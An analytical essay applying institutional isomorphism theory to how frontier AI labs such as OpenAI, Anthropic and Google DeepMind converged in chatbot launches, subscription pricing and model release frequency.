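# Commercial convergence among AI labs founded for different purposes

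## Institutional isomorphism and the labs' founding purposes

Commercial convergence among AI labs occurs when labs founded for different purposes come to release, sell and finance AI in similar ways. The term here covers frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current capability. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and hoped to apply general AI to scientific problems. Facebook, now Meta, opened a research laboratory called FAIR in 2013. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and Anthropic as a safety research company in 2021. Mistral in France, xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China followed in 2023.

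Comparing the labs' products, release dates, customers and funding can show whether they now behave alike. The causes are harder to establish, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. A lab may copy a rival's product because the product makes money, because the rival is famous, or because an investor insists on it. Two labs may also arrive at the same product without copying. Sociologists who study organisations explain part of this problem with the theory of institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations in one field become alike for reasons other than greater efficiency.

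### Why organisations in a field become alike

The theory comes from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, young faculty members at Yale around 1980. Each had already studied an industry that was losing its variety. As Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied New England performance venues, which offered minstrel shows alongside readings from Shakespeare in the mid-nineteenth century and later separated popular from elite programmes. Powell had studied American book publishing, where family firms with general lists became trade, scholarly or popular houses as large corporations bought them.

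DiMaggio and Powell published their explanation in 1983 as *The Iron Cage Revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell 2000). The "iron cage" is Max Weber's image for the constraints of bureaucracy and rational calculation. Weber attributed their spread mainly to the market and the modern state. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the market had since become less important, and that the state and the professions now drove most of the spread. The result was a paradox: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them." Each manager makes a sensible reform, but the reforms resemble one another, so the field becomes less varied.

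In this theory, a field is the set of organisations that together form a recognised area of activity. It is wider than a market because it includes rivals and their suppliers, funders, customers and regulators. A field gradually takes shape as its members interact more often, form a hierarchy and alliances, have more information about one another to process, and come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. AI labs show several of these signs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily share some safety information. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek are not among the members listed, so this particular tie does not include every frontier developer.

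DiMaggio and Powell distinguished three mechanisms that make organisations within a field more alike. One is coercive pressure, or pressure to conform from those an organisation depends on, such as funders, suppliers and governments. Harrison's example is WNET, a public television station in New York that relied on government funding. The Reagan administration cut that funding heavily, and the station came under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.

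Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy prominent organisations when nobody knows what works. WNET is an example of this too. Its many small departments ran themselves until consultants advised a more top-down structure, after which the station looked much like any other broadcaster. According to Harrison, the advice was meant to make a sleepy non-profit seem modern, which improved its image but not necessarily its programmes. DiMaggio and Powell thought consulting firms generally spread a few organisational models across the country in this way.

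Normative pressure makes organisations alike through shared training, professional standards and staff who move between them. Powell saw a small instance from an office window at Yale in 1979. Students who came to class in jeans and bright colours changed into white shirts, navy jackets and pencil skirts when recruiters arrived from Bain, McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group. They had learned what a businessperson was supposed to look like before any of those firms employed them. People who have absorbed the same standard carry it to whichever employer hires them, so the employers grow alike without dealing with one another.

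The WNET story also shows that the mechanisms can be hard to separate. Budget cuts, political critics and consultants all affected the station in the same period, so someone comparing only the organisation charts from before and after could not tell which of them had changed its structure.

### Where competition is fierce

Forty years after the article, Powell (2023) summarised its argument in 75 words in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture at the University of Bergen that reused the article's title. He explicitly states a condition that many users of the theory leave out. He first argues that organisations in the same niche will become similar if competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense. He credits this point to Michael Hannan and John Freeman, sociologists who studied organisations as populations in which some forms survive and others die out.

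The rest of the argument applies only where that first condition fails. In that case organisations may still become more similar, provided that they belong to a well-structured field and that at least one of the following holds:

- they are subject to common sources of formal or informal regulation (the coercive mechanism);
- success is ambiguous or unpredictable (the mimetic mechanism);
- they are sites of active professional projects or subject to certification (the normative mechanism).

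The two halves differ in strength, since organisations "will" become similar under fierce competition but only "may" under the institutional conditions. The order also matters, because anyone explaining why a group of firms is growing alike has to ask first whether the market rewards one way of operating and punishes the others. If it does, the likeness is competitive isomorphism and needs no institutional explanation.

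This ordering makes the 1983 theory awkward to apply to AI labs, because the labs compete hard. Felstead describes "intense commercial competitive pressure" and a furious race towards more powerful systems, and cites valuations in the billions of dollars and ever-growing pay packages for leading researchers. Felstead is making a legal case for letting labs cooperate on safety under US antitrust law, and assumes the rivalry without measuring it, though few people who follow the industry would dispute it. If the assumption holds, competition can explain much of the likeness among the labs. Once one lab shows that customers will pay for a certain product, its rivals have an ordinary business reason to offer the same. The institutional mechanisms are then useful only if they explain similarities that competition does not.

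The labs may have more discretion than the word "race" suggests. Powell's first clause sets two conditions, fierce competition and intense selection, and a field can have fierce competition without intense selection. Selection means that organisations which choose badly shrink or disappear. A lab whose parent company earns its money elsewhere, or whose investors tolerate years of losses, can compete hard for users and staff and still keep an unprofitable practice for a long time.

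Selection also affects some practices more than others. A lab that overprices its subscription will see the effect in its sales within weeks. A lab that publishes a weak safety framework (rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) gets no such signal, because the accidents the rules should prevent are rare or have not yet happened. Powell states the conditions for whole organisations. Applied to single practices, they suggest that competition should best explain products and prices, and that regulation or copying should best explain policies whose payoff nobody can observe.

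Powell's first clause covers organisations in the same niche, meaning those that depend on the same resources. A non-profit funded by donations and a company that sells software are not in the same niche, so the market cannot select between them. Competition can therefore explain why labs that already sell chatbots sell them in similar ways. It explains less well why a lab with no need for customers began to seek them, which is the step that most needs explaining for the labs that started furthest from the market.

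### Five explanations and their traces

Telling the causes apart requires knowing what evidence each would leave. DiMaggio and Powell made formal predictions for their own mechanisms, concerning dependence, uncertainty and professional training. For the labs, it is more useful to also consider competition and technology, and to ask what order of events each explanation implies.

| Explanation | How it makes labs alike | Trace it should leave |
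|---|---|---|
| Competition | The market rewards one way of operating and punishes the others | Labs adopt a practice after a rival has shown that it pays, and labs that hold out lose customers or money |
| Mimicry | Labs copy a prominent lab because nobody knows what works | Labs adopt a practice before anyone knows the payoff, and they copy the best-known lab |
| Dependence on funders or states | Investors, suppliers or governments attach conditions to what they provide | Change coincides with a deal or a rule, and labs with different backers change differently |
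| Shared staff and norms | People carry habits and standards from one lab to the next | Change follows the arrival of people from a lab that already had the practice |
| Shared technology | A technical advance makes the same product possible everywhere | Labs arrive independently at about the same time, soon after the advance |

Competition and mimicry both involve copying, but they differ in whether the payoff was known beforehand, which is often hard to establish. A lab's rivals may hear about its revenue from investors or new recruits months before newspapers report it, so copying that looks blind from outside may have been well informed. Managers can also act on a reasonable forecast of profit before any profit exists.

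*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) describes a further kind of imitation that fits neither label neatly. Organisations and states sometimes adopt a model because it has worked elsewhere and copying it is easier than learning from scratch. Meiji Japan, for example, modelled its army, police and civil law on those of several European states. Foreign pressure contributed, since recognition as a sovereign state depended on reform, but Japanese reformers also wanted the institutions for their own ends. When a commercial lab copies a product that has already sold well elsewhere, this counts as competition, but if it copies the product because the leading lab has just announced it, this counts as mimicry.

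The entry on dependence covers more than coercion in the everyday sense. In a list of objections to the original article, Powell remarked that coercive isomorphism "sounds like" resource dependence, the older idea that whoever controls a resource can steer those who need it. An investor who will only fund a company of a certain legal form, or a cloud provider that wants a share of sales, can change a lab through the terms of an offer, without giving an order. But such power doesn't always make organisations alike. Beckert observes that colonial powers built institutions in their colonies quite unlike those at home, because they had no interest in extending the same political rights. Similarly, a parent company that wants its lab to do research and leave selling to other divisions would keep that lab different from its rivals. The trace for dependence therefore includes a difference between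 labs with different backers, since owners are an unlikely cause if labs with very different owners all change in the same month.

Movements of staff are easier to trace than the spread of norms. If people from one lab take senior posts at another, and the second lab adopts one of the first lab's practices within a year or so, shared staff is a plausible cause. It is more plausible if labs that hired nobody from the first lab did not change. But a lab that has just raised a large sum tends to hire from its rivals and launch new products at the same time, so the hires may be a result of the new strategy rather than its cause.

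Comparing the time between two launches with the time the product took to build can help show whether shared technology, rather than copying, led two labs to the same product. If a product takes six months to build and two labs launch it three weeks apart, the later lab cannot have started in response to the earlier launch. It may have heard rumours, but the simplest explanation is that it arrived at the product independently. A gap of a year is consistent with either copying or slower independent work.

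A case that shows several of these traces at once does little to decide between the explanations. Cases where the explanations imply different outcomes are more informative, especially those in which a practice failed to spread. If a famous lab did something conspicuous and the others ignored it, that counts against mimicry. If one lab refused to adopt a profitable practice, competition was too weak to force it to, and something about its owners, staff or rules probably prevented it.

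### What the labs first said they would do

All of this depends on the labs having been different at first. Their early statements show that they were, though not in the ways their reputations suggest.

DeepMind is known as the lab for scientific discovery, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis describes its origin that way. He told Fortune that the company set out in 2010 with "the mission of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". It wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence, a system with the range of human intellectual ability, and to apply it above all to scientific problems. Google DeepMind likewise says it began as a research lab that brought together machine learning, neuroscience, mathematics and engineering. Both accounts date from many years after the founding.

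When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (Collins, 2014) quoted the company's website, which described building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and then listed markets for them: "Our first commercial applications are in simulations, e-commerce and games." The lab with the most scientific reputation thus named its intended markets most plainly. The sale then removed any urgency about reaching those markets, because Google could pay for research without waiting for DeepMind to find customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google had $56.5 billion to spare at the time.

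OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December 2015 described a non-profit research company that would work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys, had committed a total of $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. But when it later created a company that could pay investors a limited return, OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

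Even in 2015 the promise of openness had limits. In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies. On an early mission page, it promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but added that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The launch text exists in two versions. In the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch, OpenAI said it wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".

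OpenAI's promise to publish made an exception for safety but none for commercial advantage, so holding a model back would not necessarily break it. Whether a later refusal to publish departed from the founding purpose depends on the reason for the refusal.

In its first announcement, on 28 May 2021, Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company and reported that it had raised $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic 2021). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the goal was research that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy in a way that benefits people. For the time being, the company expected to "concentrate on research", and it named no product or type of customer. In its next funding round, of $580 million, Anthropic still said the money was for infrastructure to run experiments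 on the safety of large models.

Anthropic nevertheless differed from the OpenAI of 2015 in its funding. OpenAI's money had come from donors, while Anthropic's came from investors who bought shares. Investors may be patient, and some of Anthropic's were philanthropists interested in safety, but shareholders have a claim on future profits that donors lack. Anthropic also began with a team that had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and on the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Later similarities between the two labs may therefore partly reflect the people and knowledge they had in common from Anthropic's founding.

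| Lab | Purpose in its own words | First plan for releasing work | First plan for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (founded 2010, website of 2014) | To build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" | Commercial applications | Simulations, e-commerce and games |
| OpenAI (2015) | To "benefit humanity as a whole" | Papers, blog posts and code, with patents shared | Donations, with $1 billion committed |
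| Anthropic (2021) | To build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" | Research first, deployment afterwards | Shares sold to investors, with $124 million raised |

The remaining four labs had different origins and therefore different funders, which makes them a useful check on the explanation based on dependence. FAIR was a department of Facebook, which funded it from its advertising business and let its researchers publish. Mistral was a venture-backed start-up whose founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta. Musk, a former co-chair of OpenAI, founded xAI. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek also started after the success of ChatGPT, when any founder could see what a commercial AI lab looked like.

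The three statements in the table differ far more about money and publication than about technology. DeepMind wanted general-purpose algorithms, OpenAI wrote of machines that might one day match people at almost every intellectual task, and Anthropic wanted systems that were general as well as reliable. All three sought general AI from the beginning. This gives some initial support to shared technology as an explanation for their convergence, because labs that pursue the same technical goal by similar methods are likely to face the same costs and be able to build the same products.

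Labs write founding statements for people they want to attract, so the statements record what a lab wanted others to expect of it. In its announcement, OpenAI hoped that its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", which is an appeal to possible recruits. A record of what a lab did in its first years is a better baseline where one exists, and the founding statement then helps mainly to show whether a later practice was a change of plan.

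### What would count as convergence

Labs converge when they differ less on a given measure than they did at the start. They can all become more commercial without converging. Suppose one lab gets none of its income from customers and another gets 40 per cent, and five years later the figures are 50 and 90 per cent. Some common cause has made both labs much more commercial, but the gap between them is still 40 points.

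Convergence can be defined mathematically. Let *x* be a measure, such as the share of income that comes from customers, and let *S*(*t*) be the spread of *x* across a fixed group of labs at time *t*, for instance the difference between the highest and lowest values. The labs have converged on *x* between an early date *t*₀ and a later date *t*₁ if *S*(*t*₁) is smaller than *S*(*t*₀). Because labs can converge on one measure and diverge on another, judging their overall convergence requires several measures: what they release, how often and on what terms, who they sell to, and where their capital comes from.

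Whether two labs have converged can depend on the scale used to compare them. If one lab releases a new flagship model every twelve months and another every six, and later they do so every four months and every two, the gap has shrunk from six months to two. By that measure the labs have converged, but the ratio between them is unchanged, since the faster one still releases twice as often. For release frequency, customers probably notice the gap in months, while the ratio is more informative about how the labs are organised. Either scale is defensible, as long as it is the same for both dates.

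The comparison also has to follow the same labs over time. A field can become more uniform without any member changing, because unusual organisations close or sell themselves and new ones start out in the standard form. Such selection does occur, and it is what Hannan and Freeman had in mind, but it differs from an existing lab changing course. A company that began selling a chatbot in 2023 and still sells one has not converged. For DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the comparison runs from their first years to the present. The entrants of 2023 are better evidence of what founders took for granted by then.

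Organisations may also converge on several types rather than one. Powell's publishers settled into trade, scholarly and popular houses, and the houses within each type came to resemble one another. AI labs could divide in a similar way, for example into those that sell access to closed models and those that publish open weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify a model. Differences within each type might then shrink while the spread across all the labs stayed wide, and a single figure for the field would not show this convergence.

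A lab may formally adopt a practice while its staff work as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Two labs with near-identical safety frameworks may differ greatly in how strictly they apply them, and labs with different legal forms may run their sales departments in the same way. Measures of conduct, such as release dates, prices and sources of revenue, are therefore safer guides than charters and policies.

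## The chatbot subscription, 2022 to 2025

In November 2022 no frontier lab sold the public a subscription to a chatbot. By April 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a free version, a standard plan at $20 a month and a premium plan at up to $200.

Other labs already had chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had LaMDA, which became famous in the summer of 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient, and which Grant and Metz of the New York Times thought could rival ChatGPT. DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, which it trained with human feedback much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Meta had already released BlenderBot, which flopped. Labs with different owners and purposes had thus built similar systems at about the same time, as one would expect if shared technology drove the convergence.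 But technology doesn't explain why most of them kept their chatbots from the public, or why they then released them within a few months of one another.

### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why. The company generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publishing the methods. By this account, Anthropic was less concerned about Claude harming its users than about a public release prompting other labs to speed up AI development.

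A June 2026 Reuters investigation, published in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and in Inside Retail, reported that rumours of Anthropic's secret project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to produce a chatbot as fast as they could. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

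Training and testing a large language model takes more than two weeks, so the rumour can only have affected the release date. Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately building a chat interface. Company officials had at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If that plan would otherwise have gone ahead, the rumour brought the launch forward by three to four months.

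The Reuters account relies on four unnamed people who were recalling events from three and a half years earlier, days after both companies had filed to go public. Earlier accounts give other reasons. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn in favour of more specialised tools, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives had spent a whole meeting, weeks before the launch, debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, Altman favoured "just trying it". These accounts are compatible, since a rumour about a rival could easily have settled an existing argument.

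### A launch without a business plan

All the accounts agree that OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's success. Lightcap said that the company saw itself largely as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, and that it did not have enough chips to serve a large audience. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. A column in the Khaleej Times recounted that some employees doubted it would succeed because BlenderBot had failed only months earlier. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a free research preview, meant to gather feedback and reveal the system's strengths and weaknesses. BNN Bloomberg reported that in February 2023 OpenAI was still looking for a business model that would cover its running costs, and that the service by then had so many users that it was frequently overloaded.

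OpenAI rushed out its most important product before anyone knew it would bring in money. No rival lab had yet made money from a chatbot, which rules out the simplest competitive explanation. Mimicry also fits badly, although such uncertainty should favour it. Meta, the prominent company with a public chatbot, had set a discouraging example, and Anthropic was a small start-up with no product for OpenAI to copy.

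In the Reuters account, Altman acted pre-emptively. He did not want to be second, whatever the product turned out to be worth. This is competition in the ordinary sense of rivalry, but not the selection by results that Hannan and Freeman had in mind, because no lab had yet succeeded or failed in the market.

### Google's "code red"

Google's management had more to lose. Grant and Metz, drawing on an internal memo and audio recording, reported in December 2022 that management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of many groups, and staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments had moved to developing new AI products before a conference in May. By 22 December other outlets were repeating the story, including SiliconANGLE in *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022).

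Before ChatGPT's release, Google had commercial reasons to keep LaMDA out of its search engine. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in 2021, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. A chatbot that invented facts or produced hate speech could also damage a brand Google had spent decades building. Both problems remained after ChatGPT's release, but people could now take their questions elsewhere, so holding LaMDA back no longer protected the search business.

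Pichai (2023) announced Google's chatbot, Bard, in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. Google released it first to selected testers, then to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google was still careful to protect its main business, search. Hsiao and Collins (2023) described Bard as a complement to Google Search in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, and Bard included a button that sent users to Search.

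A month later Google merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and the Brain team, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis told staff on 20 April that the work now required "greater speed" and simpler decisions, and spoke of delivering research and products together (Google DeepMind, 2023). A vice-president of product joined his leadership team. In a note Google published the same day, Pichai said the unit's research would help power the company's next products and services. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, saw the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind.

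For nine years, Google's money had spared DeepMind the need to find customers. ChatGPT threatened the business that supplied that money, and Google then reorganised the lab around products. The pressure therefore came from competition and reached DeepMind through its dependence on Google. Ownership is unlikely to explain the wider pattern. Google had by then invested about $300 million in Anthropic for only a minority stake, yet Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March, a week before the public could use Bard.

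### Why a cautious lab launched anyway

Anthropic wrote in *Core views*, published six days before the launch, that it had changed course because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. If Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid showing other labs what was possible, it had less reason to do so once ChatGPT had shown them.

A lab that holds back a product only to avoid leading a race will stop waiting as soon as another lab leads. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI launched first because it had heard about Claude. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude delayed its own product without preventing the race it feared. The decision may even have started the race slightly early, though OpenAI would probably have launched some sort of assistant within months anyway.

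The smaller gap removed an objection to releasing Claude, and one likely motive for the release was money. Anthropic expected the computing power behind the largest models to keep growing, and remarked that training them still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. A company that expects bills on that scale needs customers, or investors who believe that customers will come.

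User feedback was another reason for release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) said that several months of closed trials with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had let it test its systems "in the wild". OpenAI and Google gave much the same reason for opening ChatGPT and Bard. The shared wording could be a convention, since calling a product a "research preview" or an "experiment" also lowers expectations. But users find faults in a chatbot that its makers miss, and these systems learn partly from human ratings, so the reason is believable in all three cases.

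Anthropic also hoped to influence other developers. It argued in *Core views* that if safety research made models more useful, other companies might have a reason to invest in that research. A lab with paying customers can make that case more convincingly than one with only published papers.

The deepest motive was the fear of becoming irrelevant, and here Anthropic made a general argument that a safety lab has to work at the frontier:

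- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so nobody can study them in weaker ones.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge.
- Methods that work today may fail as models grow, and researchers need to observe how they change with scale.
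- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety might hasten the release of dangerous technology. It called this a balancing act, because too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier".

In his published note *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the document unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He argued that such a company and its founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. He also objected that Anthropic had not considered how its actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work.

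The events of November 2022 support his second objection, since a report of Anthropic's project was apparently enough to hurry OpenAI. His first objection is harder to judge from a product launch, because Anthropic could have released Claude in March 2023 whether it was sincerely balancing the risks or had given in to its incentives.

The frontier argument also has a gap. Its four points support training large models and having access to them, but none of them requires selling the models. In 2022, for example, Anthropic used Claude for research without selling it. The argument justifies sales only if no investor, donor or government will fund frontier models indefinitely without a product. That may well be true, but it makes a safety lab's commercial conduct depend on how much its rivals spend.

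### Twenty dollars, then two hundred

Anthropic first launched Claude for organisations, which had to request access. In July 2023 it opened a free chat website, Claude.ai, which made the company look like OpenAI to an ordinary user. It later added paid plans.

| Offer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public chatbot | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Claude.ai, July 2023 | 7 to 8 months |
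| Standard plan | ChatGPT Plus, 1 February 2023, $20 a month | Claude Pro, 7 September 2023, $20 a month | 7 months |
| Premium plan | ChatGPT Pro, 5 December 2024, $200 a month | Claude Max, 9 April 2025, $100 or $200 a month | 4 months |

Anthropic launched its standard plan seven months after OpenAI, mostly because it entered the consumer market later. Each company ran a free chatbot for about two months, then added a $20 monthly plan. The two plans had similar benefits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) listed access at peak times, faster responses and priority for new features, and said the income would help support free use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Pro* (2023) listed priority at busy times, early access to new features and five times the free allowance.

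Before launching Claude Pro, Anthropic polled users about plans costing as much as $50 a month, according to McKay in *Anthropic Announces Claude Pro*. The cost of running Claude would not have led it to exactly the price OpenAI had chosen. Anthropic probably matched that price because customers already knew what a chatbot cost, and a newcomer charging more would have had to explain why. OpenAI had by then been selling subscriptions for seven months, which gave Anthropic some evidence of what customers would pay, so this is ordinary competition.

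It is less clear whether the premium plans reflect informed competition or imitation, since both would look the same here. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported that the $200 plan gave unlimited access to OpenAI's most powerful models. When Anthropic followed four months later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) called it the latest company to test the limits of what consumers would pay, which suggests that those limits were still unknown. In four months, a rival could learn something about demand, but probably not whether such customers are profitable.

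Anthropic had followed OpenAI into this market, but OpenAI later copied Anthropic's pricing tiers. Anthropic had divided its Max plan in two, with five times the standard allowance for $100 and twenty times for $200. OpenAI's premium plan had begun as a single $200 offer, but it came to advertise the same two multiples at the same two prices, as Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) record in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*.

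Plans with the same price allowed different amounts of use, however. Megalaa and colleagues ran repeated test calls on each plan, recorded how far the usage meter moved, and valued the allowance at what the same use would cost a developer paying by volume. By this measure, Anthropic's subscriptions were worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's. The labs were now competing on how much use a subscription bought instead of on price, and they could change that amount without announcing it.

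They also sold that use at a heavy discount. Subscriptions brought in about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, by the same estimate, but could take up over 40 per cent of the computing power it used to run its models. The source of that estimate considered the discount defensible as a way of winning customers. It also put each company under pressure when the other offered more generous limits. When OpenAI repeatedly reset its users' limits early, Anthropic had to abandon planned cuts to its own. On 29 September 2026, the day it introduced a $500 plan, OpenAI announced that it would halve the allowance on its $200 plan (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Within weeks it had cancelled the cut, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Customers and rivals respond this quickly to few of the labs' other practices, and competition explains this one better than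 any institutional pressure does.

Chatbot subscriptions have spread well beyond the small sample of these two companies, one of which was founded by people who had left the other. By October 2026 Megalaa and colleagues were also tracking plans from Meta, whose parent business runs on advertising, from SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and from the Chinese developers Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers 17 chat, image, video and voice services, including Google's Gemini, with options ranging from free versions to plans above $200 a month.

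Anthropic has not matched OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go. OpenAI introduced the plan in India in August 2025 and extended it to 170 more countries before making it available worldwide in January 2026, when *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) called it the company's fastest-growing plan. In late 2026 Anthropic still listed nothing between its free version and Claude Pro. The two companies depend on different customers. OpenAI was counting on subscriptions to satisfy its investors and expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. A large audience on cheap plans is also useful to OpenAI because it wants to sell advertising. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and would gain little from millions of subscribers who paid a few dollars each and used computing power that its larger customers wanted.

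## How often the labs release models

After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI took nearly thirteen months to release a model that scored higher. Between January and mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced six new flagship models. Both labs have sped up, but that does not show that the field has converged on the same pace.

Faster releases and convergence between labs need separate measures. The median number of days between a lab's flagship models falls when the lab speeds up, and the spread between the labs' medians falls when their release pace becomes more alike.

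### Counting flagships

Labs choose version numbers partly for marketing, so names are a poor guide to which releases matter. The research group Epoch AI records release dates for models from all seven labs and scores them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its studies, Epoch AI often counts only models that score higher than every earlier release. Applied to one lab at a time, this rule strictly defines a new flagship as a model that scores higher than all the lab's earlier ones.

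| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | GPT-4 Turbo update (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul) |
| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude Instant 1.2 (9 Aug) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) |
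| Google | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) | 1.5 Pro (14 May), 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | 2.0 Flash Thinking update (21 Jan), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) |
| Meta | LLaMA (24 Feb), Llama 2 (18 Jul) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (8 Apr), 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug) |
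| DeepSeek | Coder (2 Nov) | V2 (7 May), V3 (26 Dec) | R1 (20 Jan), R1 update (28 May), V3.2-Exp (29 Sep), V3.2 (1 Dec) | V4 Pro (24 Apr), V4 Flash update (31 Jul), V4 Pro update (13 Aug) |
| Mistral | 7B (27 Sep), Mixtral 8x7B (11 Dec) | Large (26 Feb), Mixtral 8x22B (17 Apr), Large 2 (24 Jul), Large 2 update (18 Nov) | Medium 3 (7 May) | Medium 3.5 (28 Apr) |
| xAI | – | Grok-2 (12 Dec) | Grok 3 (9 Apr), Grok 4 (9 Jul) | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), 4.5 (8 Jul), 4.6 (12 Aug) |

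Some of Epoch's dates mark when developers could first use a version, not when the lab announced it. The table therefore takes the dates of Claude and Claude 3 from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* and that of o1 from endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained tracker. Anthropic's *Release notes* give the same dates as Epoch for every Anthropic flagship from August 2025 to June 2026. The count excludes OpenAI's "Pro" versions and treats Grok 3 and its mini version as one release. Launches on consecutive days also count as one.

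The rule has some odd results. Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic sold as its cheaper model, counts as a flagship because it outscored Claude 2. The GPT-4o update of August 2024 counts because of a quarter-point gain, far less than the index's margin of error. Without that update, OpenAI's median for 2024 would be 103 days instead of 84.

### Faster, but not clearly more alike

Each gap counts toward the year it ends. Anthropic's five gaps in 2025 were 125, 87, 75, 55 and 56 days, so its median that year was 75 days. The looser definition in the table below counts every model Epoch lists, again excluding the Pro versions, so it includes small models, cheap ones and minor updates.

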